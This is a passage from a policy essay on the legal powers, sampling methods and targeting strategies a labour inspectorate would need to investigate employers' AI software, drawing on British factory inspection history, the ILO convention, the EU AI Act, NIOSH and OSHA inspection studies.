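The 1833 inspectors could order a mill owner to keep a register of the children he employed and their hours, and to record and send in any other information about the work that they considered necessary. In 1844 Parliament ended their general power to make rules and orders, and gave them access to the registers, certificates and other documents that the factory laws required. The ILO convention similarly lets inspectors demand only documents that national law obliges the employer to keep. These would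 normally include a wage register, but not the log of a scheduling program unless some law requires the employer to keep it.

In the United States, the easiest way for inspectors to get records may be to serve a subpoena, a written order to produce documents, in a public part of the workplace. In the Barlow case, the Supreme Court rejected the Labor Department's claim that its inspectors could look through any records related to a visit without a warrant. But in *Donovan v. Lone Steer* (1984), it allowed an official to serve a subpoena for payroll records in a motel's public lobby. He needed no warrant because the motel could challenge the subpoena in court before it faced any penalty.

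An official can also subpoena a software provider, but the provider and its customers may each refer the official to the other, as Workday and its customers did with the plaintiffs suing the company. A statute could prevent this by requiring anyone who holds the records, or has a contractual right to obtain them, to produce them.

Britain's Fair Work Agency opened on 7 April 2026 and took over enforcement of the minimum wage and of the rules on employment agencies and gangmasters. Under the Employment Rights Act 2025, its officers can demand documents and information by written notice and can enter business premises to get them, but they need a warrant to enter a home. If they suspect that a program has pushed pay below the minimum wage by rounding down shifts, they can ask for the program's records. They cannot use these powers to investigate a biased hiring tool or a dangerous pace of work,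 because other public bodies enforce the law on discrimination and safety.

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed provisions on access to AI records. It treats most software for hiring, promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers as "high-risk", along with software that assigns tasks on the basis of a person's behaviour or traits. Three of its articles matter most to an inspector:

- **Article 26** obliges deployers to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, for at least six months. It also obliges employers to tell workers and their representatives before they start using such a system.
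- **Article 74** gives market surveillance authorities full access to a provider's documentation and to the data it used to train and test the system. They can demand the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and if tests and documents have not settled the question.
- **Article 77** lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain the documentation that the Act requires. If this is not enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. Each government decides which bodies qualify.

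The duties for high-risk systems at work were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed on a new date, 2 December 2027. The delay covers the chapter that contains Article 26 and the duty to write technical documentation, but not the chapter that contains Articles 74 and 77, which was due to apply from August 2026. On that timetable, officials can already ask for technical documentation and logs, although providers do not yet have to write the documentation and employers do not yet have to keep the logs.

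Even when Article 26 applies, it will leave gaps. Employers have to keep only the logs under their control. If the logs are on the provider's servers, Article 19 requires the provider to keep them, so an inspector has to find out who holds which logs before asking for them. The six-month retention period is also short. The Fair Work Agency can pursue unpaid minimum wages going back six years, and American workers can claim two years of back pay under federal law, or three if the employer broke the law wilfully. An employer could lawfully delete the logs long before a wage claim expires, unless another law required it to keep them as pay records.

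The EU's Platform Work Directive requires more disclosure about the software but covers far fewer workers. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Digital platforms must tell their workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and which factors those systems use. They must give labour authorities the same information on request, along with the number of people who work through them and the terms of that work. Courts or authorities must also be able to order a platform to disclose evidence, including confidential information. A directive binds governments, not companies, so in a country that has missed the deadline, labour inspectors generally cannot rely on these provisions against a platform.

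### Questioning workers in private

The 1833 Act let factory inspectors summon anyone and question them on oath, but it did not mention doing so in private. In 1844 Parliament allowed inspectors to question alone anyone who worked at the factory or had done so in the previous two months, and to require a signed declaration that the answers were true. It also made hiding a child from an inspector an offence.

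The ILO convention also lets inspectors question people alone or before witnesses. It requires them to keep the source of a complaint secret and bars them from telling the employer that a complaint prompted the visit. US federal safety law lets inspectors question workers privately. In Britain, safety inspectors can require answers from anyone they reasonably believe can help, and the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 retains the signed declaration. The person answering can choose someone to sit in, so a worker can bring a colleague and keep the manager out.

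Software makes it harder to keep workers' interviews with inspectors private. In a warehouse that times every scan, a twenty-minute interview shows up as twenty minutes without a scan. The employer can work out who talked, and the system may automatically count the gap against the worker. An inspector could reduce the risk by interviewing people after their shifts, or by interviewing so many that the complainant does not stand out. The law could also require the employer to exclude interview time from any score.

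The people who understand the software may not work for the employer. A hospital's payroll manager may know that the program deducts half an hour for lunch, but the consultant who set it up three years ago works for the vendor. The 1844 power covered only people in the factory or its school and those who had recently worked at the factory, so it would not have covered the consultant. The British power of 1974 would cover the consultant, at least in safety cases, so it is the better model for software.

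### Ordering a stop

The early British inspectors could punish an owner but had no express power to stop a dangerous machine. As magistrates, they could hear cases under the Act and impose fines of £1 to £20, and the owner could appeal only over forged documents. The standard form of conviction allowed for an offence that the inspector had seen himself, so an inspector could write a regulation, see an owner break it, and convict him. Parliament removed both the judicial and the rule-making powers in 1844, and there seems little reason to restore either.

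Under the ILO convention, inspectors can order changes to a plant within a set time where health or safety requires it, or measures with immediate effect if the danger is imminent. National law may allow an appeal. Where a country's legal system does not allow inspectors to give orders, they can apply to another authority to issue them. Britain's safety inspectors can issue a notice prohibiting an activity if they believe it carries a risk of serious personal injury, while OSHA in the United States has to ask a federal court for an order.

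The convention's power covers machinery and "working methods", which could plausibly include a pace of work set by software. It does not cover wrong pay or discrimination, where the harm is rarely an emergency and money can usually make up for at least some of it later.

A stop order for software also needs to be narrow. Ordering a provider to switch off a hiring product could affect thousands of employers who had done nothing wrong, and a hospital cannot safely run for long without its rota. In most cases it would be enough to order one employer to suspend one automatic action, such as writing up the slowest five per cent of workers, and leave the rest of the system running. The inspector would have to check that the employer had not told its managers to write up the same people by hand.

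### Publishing what no rule covers

The ILO convention requires inspectors to report to the authorities any "defects or abuses" that no law forbids. In the United States, Congress gave a similar task to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a research agency with no power to punish anyone. According to NIOSH, its Health Hazard Evaluation programme investigates workplaces on request and at no charge, and covers chemicals, muscle and joint strain, and stress at work.

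*Requests for Health Hazard Evaluations* (1972), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets an employer, a union or an employee with the written backing of two colleagues ask NIOSH for an evaluation. NIOSH officers may then enter without delay, question people privately and copy the records that safety law requires "and any other related records", which goes well beyond the ILO's limit. The employer must normally post the findings near the affected workers for 30 days. If NIOSH finds that a substance is harmful and that no safety standard covers it, it must send the finding to the Secretary of Labor immediately. The regulations do not specify whether or when the Secretary must reply, so a finding could be filed and not acted on, like the reports on Centralia.

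NIOSH used these powers to study electronic monitoring more than thirty years ago. In 1989 the telephone company US West and its union jointly asked whether computer work was harming directory assistance operators. Hales, Sauter and colleagues (1992), in *US West Communications*, examined 533 workers in three metropolitan areas, some of whom worked under electronic performance monitoring. The company's computers estimated how many keys each operator pressed in a day. About 22 per cent of the workers had a neck, arm or hand disorder that might have come from their work. To the surprise of both the company and the union, the operators were not the worst affected group.

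None of the eleven measures of monitoring was associated with the disorders doctors found on examination, but five were associated with worse self-reported symptoms. The number of keystrokes made no apparent difference. Hales and colleagues warned that they had tested 72 possible causes against nine outcomes. At the usual five per cent threshold, about 32 of those 648 combinations would look significant by chance even if there were no real associations. Workers in pain may also resent monitoring more, so the symptoms could have come first. The study took three years, which is too slow for a company that changes its software every month, but no outsider could have done it without the company's records.

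The programme has a legal weakness that could matter for AI. Outside mining, its regulations define an evaluation as a study of a "substance", meaning a chemical, a biological agent or dust. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Occupational Safety and Health Investigations of Places of Employment* gives NIOSH broader authority to investigate workplaces, but an employer that did not want officials looking at its pace-setting software might still use the narrower definition to challenge an evaluation in court. US West had no reason to object because it had asked for its study.

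Staffing has been a more immediate problem than legal definitions. In 2025 the Trump administration moved to cut about 873 NIOSH jobs, and CBS News reported that new evaluations had already been on hold for several weeks. NPR's *Trump cuts demolish agency focused on toxic chemicals and workplace hazards* (2025) reports that a scientist in one division estimated about 30 evaluations would never be finished. Marshal Cummings, a union leader at a Wyoming mine, had been expecting three investigators to look into the dust there. InvestigateWest's *Undermined* reports that one of them emailed him on 9 April that she had been fired, along with everyone who ran the programme.

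The administration reinstated about 300 NIOSH staff in May 2025, according to AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists. CBS News reported at the time that the reversed layoffs included those in the evaluation programme. The administration withdrew the remaining layoffs in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Reverses Deep Cuts to Safety Agency, Reinstating Hundreds* (2026). Nobody outside the government seems to know how many people had found other jobs by then. Congress gave NIOSH $366.8 million for the 2026 financial year, according to UCSF's *Victory! NIOSH Staff Reinstated!*.

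NIOSH (2026) reports that in 2025 the programme made 14 site visits and emergency deployments, to 12 workplaces, and published 18 final reports. According to PolicyRisk's *CDC Seeks Input on Workplace Hazard Surveys Again* (2026), it normally gets about 250 requests a year and visits about a quarter of those workplaces, which would be roughly 60. The two sources may not count visits in exactly the same way, but the drop is large. The programme is still taking requests, and in June CDC (2026), NIOSH's parent agency, asked for comments on how it collects information for them. NIOSH kept its legal right to enter workplaces throughout, but for some weeks it had almost no staff to send.

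NIOSH publishes its site reports online without the names of companies or employees, which probably makes employers more willing to cooperate. But if a fault lies in a payroll product, other hospitals that use it need to know its name and version. An inspectorate could withhold the employer's name and publish the provider's, after giving the provider a short time to correct factual errors.

### The powers a new service would need

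A service that gathers evidence on AI at work could manage with fewer powers than the inspectors of 1833 had, provided that some of them reach the provider as well as the employer. It would need to be able to:

1. enter any workplace without notice during working hours, with a quick way to get a warrant where the constitution requires one;
2. obtain logs, settings, contracts and payroll data from whoever holds them or can get them, whether or not another law requires anyone to keep them;
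3. order an employer or provider to preserve records, and to start recording something for a limited time if nobody records it now;
4. question anyone with relevant knowledge in private, including the provider's staff, with protection against retaliation;
5. suspend a specific automated action that threatens serious injury, subject to a prompt appeal;
6. publish its findings, including on harms that no rule covers, and require a named authority to reply by a fixed date.

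The inspectorate does not need the power to write rules or judge cases. If inspectors could also convict employers, employers would have good reason to tell them as little as possible.

### Trade secrets, privacy and self-incrimination

Providers are likely to object that inspectors will leak their trade secrets. The ILO convention obliges inspectors to keep commercial secrets even after they leave the service, with penalties if they do not. Under NIOSH's more detailed procedure, the employer says at the start of a visit what is secret. If NIOSH disagrees, it must give at least 15 days' notice before removing the protection, and the employer can ask the director to reconsider.

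A small company whose ranking method is its only asset might fairly object that no penalty would repair the damage from a leak, but inspectors seldom need the method. To check whether a hospital underpaid its nurses, they need the lunch setting and the clock-in times, neither of which is much of a secret. Where the method is in dispute, as with Uber's pricing, they could examine it on the company's computers and take away only their notes.

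The privacy objection is more serious, because the records describe workers who have not agreed to the inspection. A log can show where a driver went on his day off. NIOSH may copy employment and medical records, and federal privacy law governs how it keeps them, according to a reprint of the Code of Federal Regulations. NIOSH needs the employee's consent for a medical examination. Asking each worker for consent would not work for logs, since a sample without the people who refused could hide the pattern inspectors are looking for, much as missing data did in New York's hiring audits. Inspectors would do better to take whole records, replace the names with codes and delete the records after a set period.

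Workers also need to know that inspectors will not share their records with other parts of the government. A warehouse worker without a visa is unlikely to talk to an inspector who shares files with the immigration police. The ILO convention says that inspectors' other duties must not damage their main work or their impartiality, and ILO experts have criticised governments that use labour inspectors for immigration checks. An AI inspectorate's founding statute should ban such sharing outright.

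British safety law requires people to answer an inspector's questions, but nobody can use the answers as evidence against them or their spouses. British minimum-wage law instead lets people refuse to answer if the answer might incriminate them. An inspectorate whose main job is to find out what happened would do better with the safety rule.

Compelling someone to hand over logs raises less legal difficulty than compelling them to answer questions. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that prosecutors should not have used answers a businessman was compelled to give. The court distinguished such answers from documents that exist independently of the suspect's will, as logs normally do. An order to start keeping a new record is closer to compelled testimony, so it should probably carry the same protection as an answer. In the United States, companies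 cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination.

Lawyers' confidentiality is likely to be an obstacle more often. An inspector who asked for Workday's bias tests would probably be refused, as the plaintiffs were. But the applicants' records exist whether or not a lawyer ever looked at them, so an inspector with the power to obtain them could run a new test.

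## Choosing which workplaces to visit

An inspectorate with all the legal powers it needs would still not know where to go first, because nobody keeps a list of the workplaces that use AI. The factory inspectors of 1833 could usually spot a cotton mill from the road, but an office whose payroll program deducts meal breaks that nobody took looks like any other office. New York City had this problem with its hiring law. The State Comptroller's office said in a press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that DCWP had trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

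A sampling frame is the list from which statisticians draw a sample. An inspectorate can find harm without one, but it cannot estimate what share of workplaces or workers the harm affects. Legislators need that figure because a few prosecutions may be enough if one employer in a hundred underpays people through badly configured software, but the law may need to change if one in five does.

### Building the list

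A vendor's customer list doesn't show which employers use its AI, because customers like Workday's choose whether to switch the AI features on. In the lawsuit against Workday, Judge Rita Lin's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) required the company to name every employer that had used its AI features since 24 September 2020, and to include common misspellings and abbreviations of their names.

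Workday had objected to showing the plaintiffs a list of its customers, saying this would be "unfairly prejudicial" to those customers and could hurt its own competitive position, according to HR Dive. Lin instead sent the list to an independent administrator, who would check each applicant's employers against it. She also ruled that the list would not be "controlling", so either side could dispute an entry, and that Workday would pay for a second check if the list was incomplete. An inspectorate could copy nearly all of this, and would not need the administrator if the law already required its staff to keep commercial secrets.

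Vendor lists would still leave gaps. They name employers rather than workplaces, so an inspector would have to find out which of a company's forty sites used the software. Companies that build their own systems, such as Amazon and Uber, would not appear on any vendor's list. An employer that appeared on three lists would also have three chances of being selected unless someone removed the duplicates.

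Inspectors can roughly estimate how many employers are missing from two lists by counting the employers that appear on both. If one list has A names, another has B, and M names appear on both, the total number of employers is about A × B / M. Suppose payroll vendors name 400 employers in a city, hiring vendors name 300, and 60 are on both lists. The estimated total is 400 × 300 / 60, or 2,000 employers, of which only 640 are on at least one list. The method assumes that being on one list makes an employer no more likely to be on the other. Big companies tend to buy both kinds of software, so the true total is probably higher.

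Public registers are a weaker source for now. Providers must enter high-risk AI systems in an EU database, including systems they claim are exempt for reasons such as performing only a narrow procedural task. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that EU legislators kept this requirement for exempt systems but simplified the procedure. The entries would let inspectors question doubtful claims of exemption. But the database mainly lists products, and private employers, unlike public authorities, do not have to register their use of high-risk systems. The delay to the high-risk duties, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms, will also leave the database with few entries for now. New York's published bias audits are no substitute, because *Null Compliance* found that the lack of a published audit does not show whether an employer uses the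 software.

The remaining option is to ask employers. An inspectorate could draw a few thousand workplaces at random from the business register that most governments already hold and send each a short compulsory questionnaire. Employers may not know whether a product counts as AI, so the questionnaire should ask what their software does, such as whether it sets shifts, times tasks, ranks applicants or calculates pay. Surveys of workers could help to check the answers.

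Between 1996 and 2011, OSHA asked 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year for their injury figures, according to *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* by Johnson, Levine and Toffel. The survey covered only hazardous industries and, until 2009, only workplaces with at least 40 employees. OSHA compared a random sample of the replies with the employers' injury logs and imposed large fines for false figures. It also sent inspectors to some of the workplaces that had not replied or had reported very few injuries. An AI inspectorate would need to make similar checks on employers who say they have no AI software.

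### How many random visits

If an inspectorate picks workplaces from its list by lot, the share of visits that find harm is a fair estimate of the share in the whole list. The number of visits it needs is

n = z² × p(1 − p) / e²

where n is the number of visits, p is the prevalence it expects and e is the margin of error it will accept. For 95 per cent confidence, z is 1.96. This means that if the inspectorate repeated the exercise many times, about 95 in every 100 of its ranges would contain the true figure. To estimate a prevalence near 10 per cent to within 3 points, it needs 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03², which comes to 385 visits.

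The size of the city makes little difference to the number of visits needed. With 20,000 workplaces on the list, correcting for size lowers the number only from 385 to 377. Halving the margin of error to 1.5 points, though, would take about 1,540 visits. OSHA paid about $3,400 for each inspection in its targeting programme in the 2000s, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. At that price, 385 visits would have cost $1.3 million. Visits that involve reading software logs would probably cost more.

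The formula assumes that inspectors learn something new from each visit, which may not be true for software. A supermarket chain often uses the same settings in every branch, so visiting a fifth branch adds little to the first four. To estimate the equivalent number of independent visits, statisticians divide the number of visits by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of branches visited per company and r, between 0 and 1, is how alike a company's branches are. If inspectors made their 385 visits to five branches each of 77 chains, and r was 0.5, the divisor would be 3 and the visits would be equivalent to about 128 independent ones. It would be better to visit one branch each of 385 companies.

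Inspectors also have to get into the workplaces chosen by lottery. In the OSHA programme, they reached only about 80 per cent of them within four years. If the employers who refuse entry have the most to hide, the estimate will be too low, and replacing them with more willing neighbours makes this worse. In the United States, choosing workplaces by lottery at least makes it easier to get a warrant.

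The bigger drawback of random visits is that most find nothing. If one workplace in a hundred has the harm, 385 visits will find about four cases.

### What complaints can and cannot tell

US state and federal safety agencies made about 100,000 inspections a year in the 2000s, and about half of them followed complaints or accidents. These figures are from *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the economist David Levine's 2012 testimony to a House subcommittee.

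Complaints can reveal abuses that inspectors had not thought to look for. The Regulatory Review's *Inspection Practices of the Past and Future* describes the *visita*, in which the Spanish crown inspected its own officials. In the 1550s the inspectors in Spanish Italy mostly caught embezzlers, because the theft showed up in the accounts. In later decades merchants, servants, slaves and country people also gave evidence, and inspectors learned, for instance, that port officials had used a plague scare to seize valuable cargo. In Naples, the *visita* that began in 1628 prosecuted more than twice as many officials as the one that began in 1559. A warehouse worker who notices that her score drops after every toilet break could give a modern inspector the same kind of lead.

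But the number of complaints depends on how many people know about the harm and dare to report it. *United Kingdom Labour Market Enforcement Strategy 2025 to 2026* (Beels, 2025) lists obstacles including visas that tie some migrants to one employer, some payslips that are too confusing to check, and some workers not knowing which agency to call.

Suppose that 2,000 of a city's 20,000 workplaces harm workers through software. Workers complain about one in five of those and, mistakenly, about one in a hundred of the rest. If inspectors visited only the workplaces that drew complaints, they would go to 400 that harm workers and 180 that don't. They would find harm on 69 per cent of their visits, although only 10 per cent of the city's workplaces are harmful, and they would miss the other 1,600 harmful workplaces.

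Responding to complaints also makes inspections look more effective than they are. Levine points out that a workplace's injury rate usually falls soon after a sudden spike, whether or not an inspector visits. If the spike prompted the visit, the inspectorate may take credit for a fall that would have happened anyway.

### Targeting by risk

An inspectorate can also choose workplaces by risk. Each year from 1999 to 2014, OSHA put about 3,500 workplaces with the highest reported injury rates on a primary list and about 7,000 with the next-highest on a secondary one. For every 100 full-time workers, workplaces on the primary lists of 2001 to 2010 averaged 12.8 injuries a year that led to time off, restricted duties or a transfer, compared with 2.3 for all private employers. Many local offices could not visit every workplace on their lists, so OSHA's software randomly chose which ones they would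 inspect.

Targeting normally finds more harm per visit if the data behind it are good. Injury reports have an obvious weakness, because employers write them. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* criticizes OSHA's method for sending inspectors to many employers who were obeying the rules, while missing dangerous ones who reported few injuries or whose hazards had not yet hurt anyone badly. Levine notes that after OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. A high reported injury rate may therefore partly reflect honest record-keeping.

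Targeted visits cannot measure how common harm is across the whole city. If inspectors find harm on 40 per cent of their visits to high-risk warehouses, that figure cannot be used to estimate the rate in hotels.

### Combining random and targeted visits

An inspectorate can get both kinds of information by dividing its list into groups, drawing lots within each group and visiting the riskier group at a higher rate. It then has to weight the results. The formula is

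P = (N₁/N) × p₁ + (N₂/N) × p₂

where P is the prevalence in the whole city, N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of workplaces in each group, N is their total, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of visits in each group that found harm.

Take a city with 2,000 warehouses and 18,000 other workplaces that use AI to manage staff. Inspectors make 200 random visits to each group.

| Group | Workplaces | Visits | Harm found | Rate | Estimated workplaces with harm |
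|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouses | 2,000 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 600 |
| Other AI users | 18,000 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 360 |
| Whole city | 20,000 | 400 | 64 | 16% raw, 4.8% weighted | 960 |

The raw rate of 16 per cent is too high because warehouses got half the visits but make up a tenth of the workplaces. Each warehouse visited represents ten warehouses, while each visit elsewhere represents ninety workplaces. Inspectors found harm in 30 per cent of the warehouses they visited and 2 per cent of the other workplaces, so the weighted rate is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 2, or 4.8 per cent. More than a third of the harmful workplaces are not warehouses, even though inspectors find harm in only one in fifty visits to such workplaces.

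The margin of error on the 4.8 per cent is about 1.9 points. A simple random sample of 400 would have given 2.1 points, so the equal split barely improves the estimate for the city. It does improve the estimate for warehouses, since a simple random sample would have included only about 40 of them. The estimate for the other workplaces is imprecise because it rests on four cases. The true rate there could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 per cent, or between 100 and 900 workplaces.

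### Harm that inspectors miss

The calculation assumes that inspectors find every case. If they find 60 per cent of cases and raise no false alarms, the true prevalence is 4.8 / 0.6, or about 8 per cent. If they also wrongly report harm at one harm-free workplace in a hundred, the estimate falls to about 6.4 per cent. Detection may also vary by type of workplace, since a punishing pace in a warehouse is easier to see than a biased rota in an office. If inspectors find 60 per cent of cases in warehouses but 30 per cent elsewhere, the estimate for the city rises to 11 per cent.

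An inspectorate can estimate its detection rate by sending two teams separately to the same workplaces. If each team finds 30 cases and 18 of them are the same, each has found 60 per cent of the other's cases, so the estimated detection rate is 60 per cent. This is the method for overlapping lists, and it has a similar weakness. If neither team can read a certain kind of log, both will miss the same cases and the estimate will be too high.

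If inspectors find no cases of a harm in n random visits, its true prevalence is probably below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the prevalence is p, the chance that all n visits miss the harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives a p of almost exactly 3/n. Finding no cases in 300 random visits therefore gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent, which could still be 200 workplaces in a city with 20,000. If inspectors detect only 60 per cent of cases, the bound rises to about 1.7 per cent, and if they cannot detect the harm at all, there is no bound.

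The rule works only for random visits. An agency that mostly waits for complaints, as DCWP did, cannot use it.

### Experiments on choosing workplaces

Levine's testimony summarised a study by Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), published in *Science*, of what happens after random inspections. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency randomly chose workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. The researchers compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar firms that had not been randomly inspected, matched by industry, region and size. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than employers' logs, because employers often keep fuller logs after an inspection, which makes injuries appear to rise.

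After a random inspection, injuries fell by 9.4 per cent compared with the other firms (95 per cent range 2.1 to 17.7), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent (range 8 to 51). The researchers found no sign of lost jobs, lower sales or more closures, though Levine told Congress that they could not rule out some harm to employment or earnings. All the firms had a single site and at least ten employees.

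Levine compared the study's design to a clinical trial, but the US Department of Labor's reviewers rated the evidence only "moderate" because the researchers did not know which firms had been in California's lottery without being picked. They had to build a comparison group by matching instead. An AI inspectorate that wants its work evaluated should keep every list it draws from, including the names it didn't pick.

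Johnson and colleagues then studied OSHA's lottery, where they had the lists. They found that an inspection led to an average of 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 per cent. The analysis they had committed to in advance gave a weaker result. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports that among 13,251 workplaces, those that won the lottery had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries over four years. The fall was 4 per cent at the workplaces that inspectors actually reached, and neither result was quite statistically significant at the usual threshold. Inspectors also visited 24 per cent of the losing workplaces within the next three years, which would shrink the measured effect. Random inspections in dangerous industries probably do reduce injuries, but 9 per cent is the more favourable estimate.

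Johnson and colleagues also tested whether OSHA could have prevented more injuries by choosing different workplaces to inspect. They used data such as each workplace's size, age, industry, credit record and past injuries to build two machine-learning models. One predicted how many injuries a workplace would have without a visit, and the other predicted how many a visit would prevent. They trained the models on half of the randomised workplaces and checked them on the other half, repeating this 250 times with different halves. OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries as it did by sending inspectors where visits would prevent the most. Sending them where the most injuries were likely would have done nearly as well. The gains were similar when the researchers used only data that OSHA would have had at the time.

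With AI at work, the employers who respond best to a visit may not be those doing the most harm, in which case visiting cooperative employers first would leave the worst-treated workers until last. If the injury results also hold for software, inspectors would lose little by choosing the workplaces where they expect the most harm.

The pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, was good at choosing which factories to inspect. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate for one group of factories, and required it to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the random visits than on the ones the regulator chose. The regulator was already visiting some of the factories it thought dirtiest as often as ten times a year, while half of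 all factories got less than one visit a year. Using a mathematical model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the regulator's chosen inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

The factor of three comes from simulation, so it is less certain than the experimental results. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would cut emissions further. Even poor information was apparently much better than none. A new AI inspectorate would start with almost none, because its officials would have no record of past visits and no visible sign like smoke to guide them. Letting them choose which workplaces to visit is likely to help little in the first year and more as they learn.

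None of these studies concerned software. The American lotteries also covered only industries that officials had already identified as dangerous, so they don't measure how many harms existed elsewhere.

### When past findings hide new harms

Suppose the inspectorate in the example makes all 400 of next year's visits to warehouses, because it found harm there fifteen times as often. It will find about 120 cases. Its records will show harm only in warehouses, and the 360 other harmful workplaces will be missing from the statistics. A program trained on those records would send inspectors back to warehouses the following year. If care homes then began using a rota program that underpaid their staff, no visit would reveal it.

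Britain's assessment of labour abuses may have this problem. Beels explains that the risk ranking rests mainly on the collective view of the three enforcement bodies that later became the Fair Work Agency. The eight sectors and areas at the top had the same ratings in 2024 as in 2023. The abuses may have persisted, and Beels writes that some of the underlying problems are complex to resolve. But a ranking based on the inspectors' own experience would look just as stable if new abuses were growing in places they never visited. Outside information can help. Construction got the highest rating partly because of reports from other organisations, even though the three bodies did little work there.

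Choosing some workplaces at random from the whole list is a more reliable correction. If a harm exists at 3 per cent of the other workplaces, 100 random visits have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. If inspectors detect 60 per cent of cases, the chance of finding the harm is 84 per cent. A hundred visits are therefore enough to discover most harms of that size, but too few to track gradual changes. To have a good chance of noticing a rise from 2 to 4 per cent, the inspectorate would need about 1,100 random visits in each of the two years being compared.

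Random visits miss cases that targeted visits would find. In the example, 100 visits to warehouses would find about 30 cases and 100 visits elsewhere about two, so the random share leaves 28 cases undiscovered for another year. The argument for accepting this loss is strongest when inspectors know least. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1 per cent of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), and an AI inspectorate would probably reach an even smaller share. With so few visits, the difference between a good and a bad risk score matters a great deal. Johnson and colleagues could measure that difference only because OSHA had chosen some workplaces at random.

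No study settles how large the random share should be. A reasonable plan would be to make at least half the visits random in the first year, apart from urgent complaints, and to reduce this towards a fifth as the risk scores prove reliable. Some of the random visits should go to employers who said they had no such software. The inspectorate should publish the results of complaint-led, targeted and random visits separately, because combining them will produce a figure like the 16 per cent.

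## Examining software during a visit

An inspector has to turn a complaint such as "the computer is unfair" into something she can count. Britain's first factory inspectors had trouble doing this even with a child's age, which sounds much simpler.

### How old is a factory child?

The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and limited those aged nine to twelve to 48 hours a week. Inspectors soon found these clauses largely unworkable because no reliable documents proved a child's age, as Kirby explains in *Certifying Surgeons, Children's Ages and Physical Growth* (2014). England did not start registering births with the state until July 1837, so before 1846 the register could not show whether a child had turned nine.

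Parents wanted the wages and mill owners wanted the labour, so hardly anyone had a reason to tell the truth about a child's age. *The Teeth a Test of Age*, a pamphlet the London dentist Edwin Saunders addressed to Parliament in 1837, describes some of the tricks. A girl of thirteen would visit the surgeon under the name of her ten-year-old sister, who then took the certificate to the mill. A Manchester solicitor knew of a child whose mother had given an age of under fifteen at one factory. Within a few months the child had a certificate at another factory for someone over 21.

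Leonard Horner, whom Martin's *Leonard Horner* calls the most influential of the first English inspectors, told the surgeons who issued certificates to trust a child's strength and appearance over any document. Unless unusually strong, a child had to be at least 3 feet 10 inches tall without shoes to pass as nine, and 4 feet 3½ inches to pass as thirteen. Some parents responded by stuffing cotton into their children's stockings, which added about an inch.

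Height is a poor guide to age. *The Teeth a Test of Age*, an 1838 review of the pamphlet, repeats Saunders's example of a boy aged eight years and four months who was five and a half inches taller than a boy three months older. Height also depends on food and work. *Gender bias in nineteenth-century England* analyses the heights of 16,402 factory children that Horner collected in 1837, and finds that the girls had fallen further behind modern standards than the boys, probably because they did housework on top of their factory shifts. Surgeons also disagreed on the minimum height for age thirteen. According to Spartacus Educational's *Factory Inspectors*, a Preston doctor, James Harrison, told Horner that he required 4 feet 3 inches, half an inch less than Horner did.

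Saunders complained that Horner's heights were too low, since another investigator had found that nine-year-olds averaged 4 feet. But Horner had set a minimum, and a minimum of 4 feet would have turned away about half of nine-year-olds. Any cut-off lets in some children who are too young and keeps out some who are old enough, and moving it reduces one error by increasing the other.

A larger problem was that Horner's rule allowed a surgeon to write "thirteen" for a child he knew to be twelve, if the child was strong enough. Horner thought strength mattered more than age, which is a reasonable view of the Act's purpose, but Parliament had written ages into it. According to Hansard, the Home Secretary, Lord John Russell, told the Commons in March 1837 that the government's lawyers had found the rule contrary to the spirit of the Act, and that he had ordered Horner to follow their opinion.

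Saunders proposed judging children's ages by counting their teeth. A nine-year-old should have all four first permanent molars and eight permanent incisors, and a thirteen-year-old should have every permanent tooth except the wisdom teeth. Nobody could fake this with cotton. He tested the method on more than a thousand children, most of them poor, whose ages he already knew. Of 708 nine-year-olds, 389, or 55 per cent, had the full set for their age. When he counted a fourth tooth as present if the other three of its kind had come through, the figure rose to 530, or 75 per cent. He judged most of the others to be eight and a half and the rest to be eight. Of 338 thirteen-year-olds, he placed 294 correctly, or 87 per cent.

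All the errors he reported made a child seem too young, which cost the family wages but did the child no harm. He reported results only for children aged nine or thirteen, so we cannot tell from his figures how many eight-year-olds would have passed as nine, the mistake the factory inspectors most needed to avoid. John Tomes, in *Lectures on Dental Physiology and Surgery* (1846), broadly confirmed the method but knew of no extensive statistics for the ages between nine and thirteen.

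A software inspector can learn from each of these tests. Horner measured something the law did not address, and Saunders checked for only one of the two possible mistakes.

### From complaint to evidence

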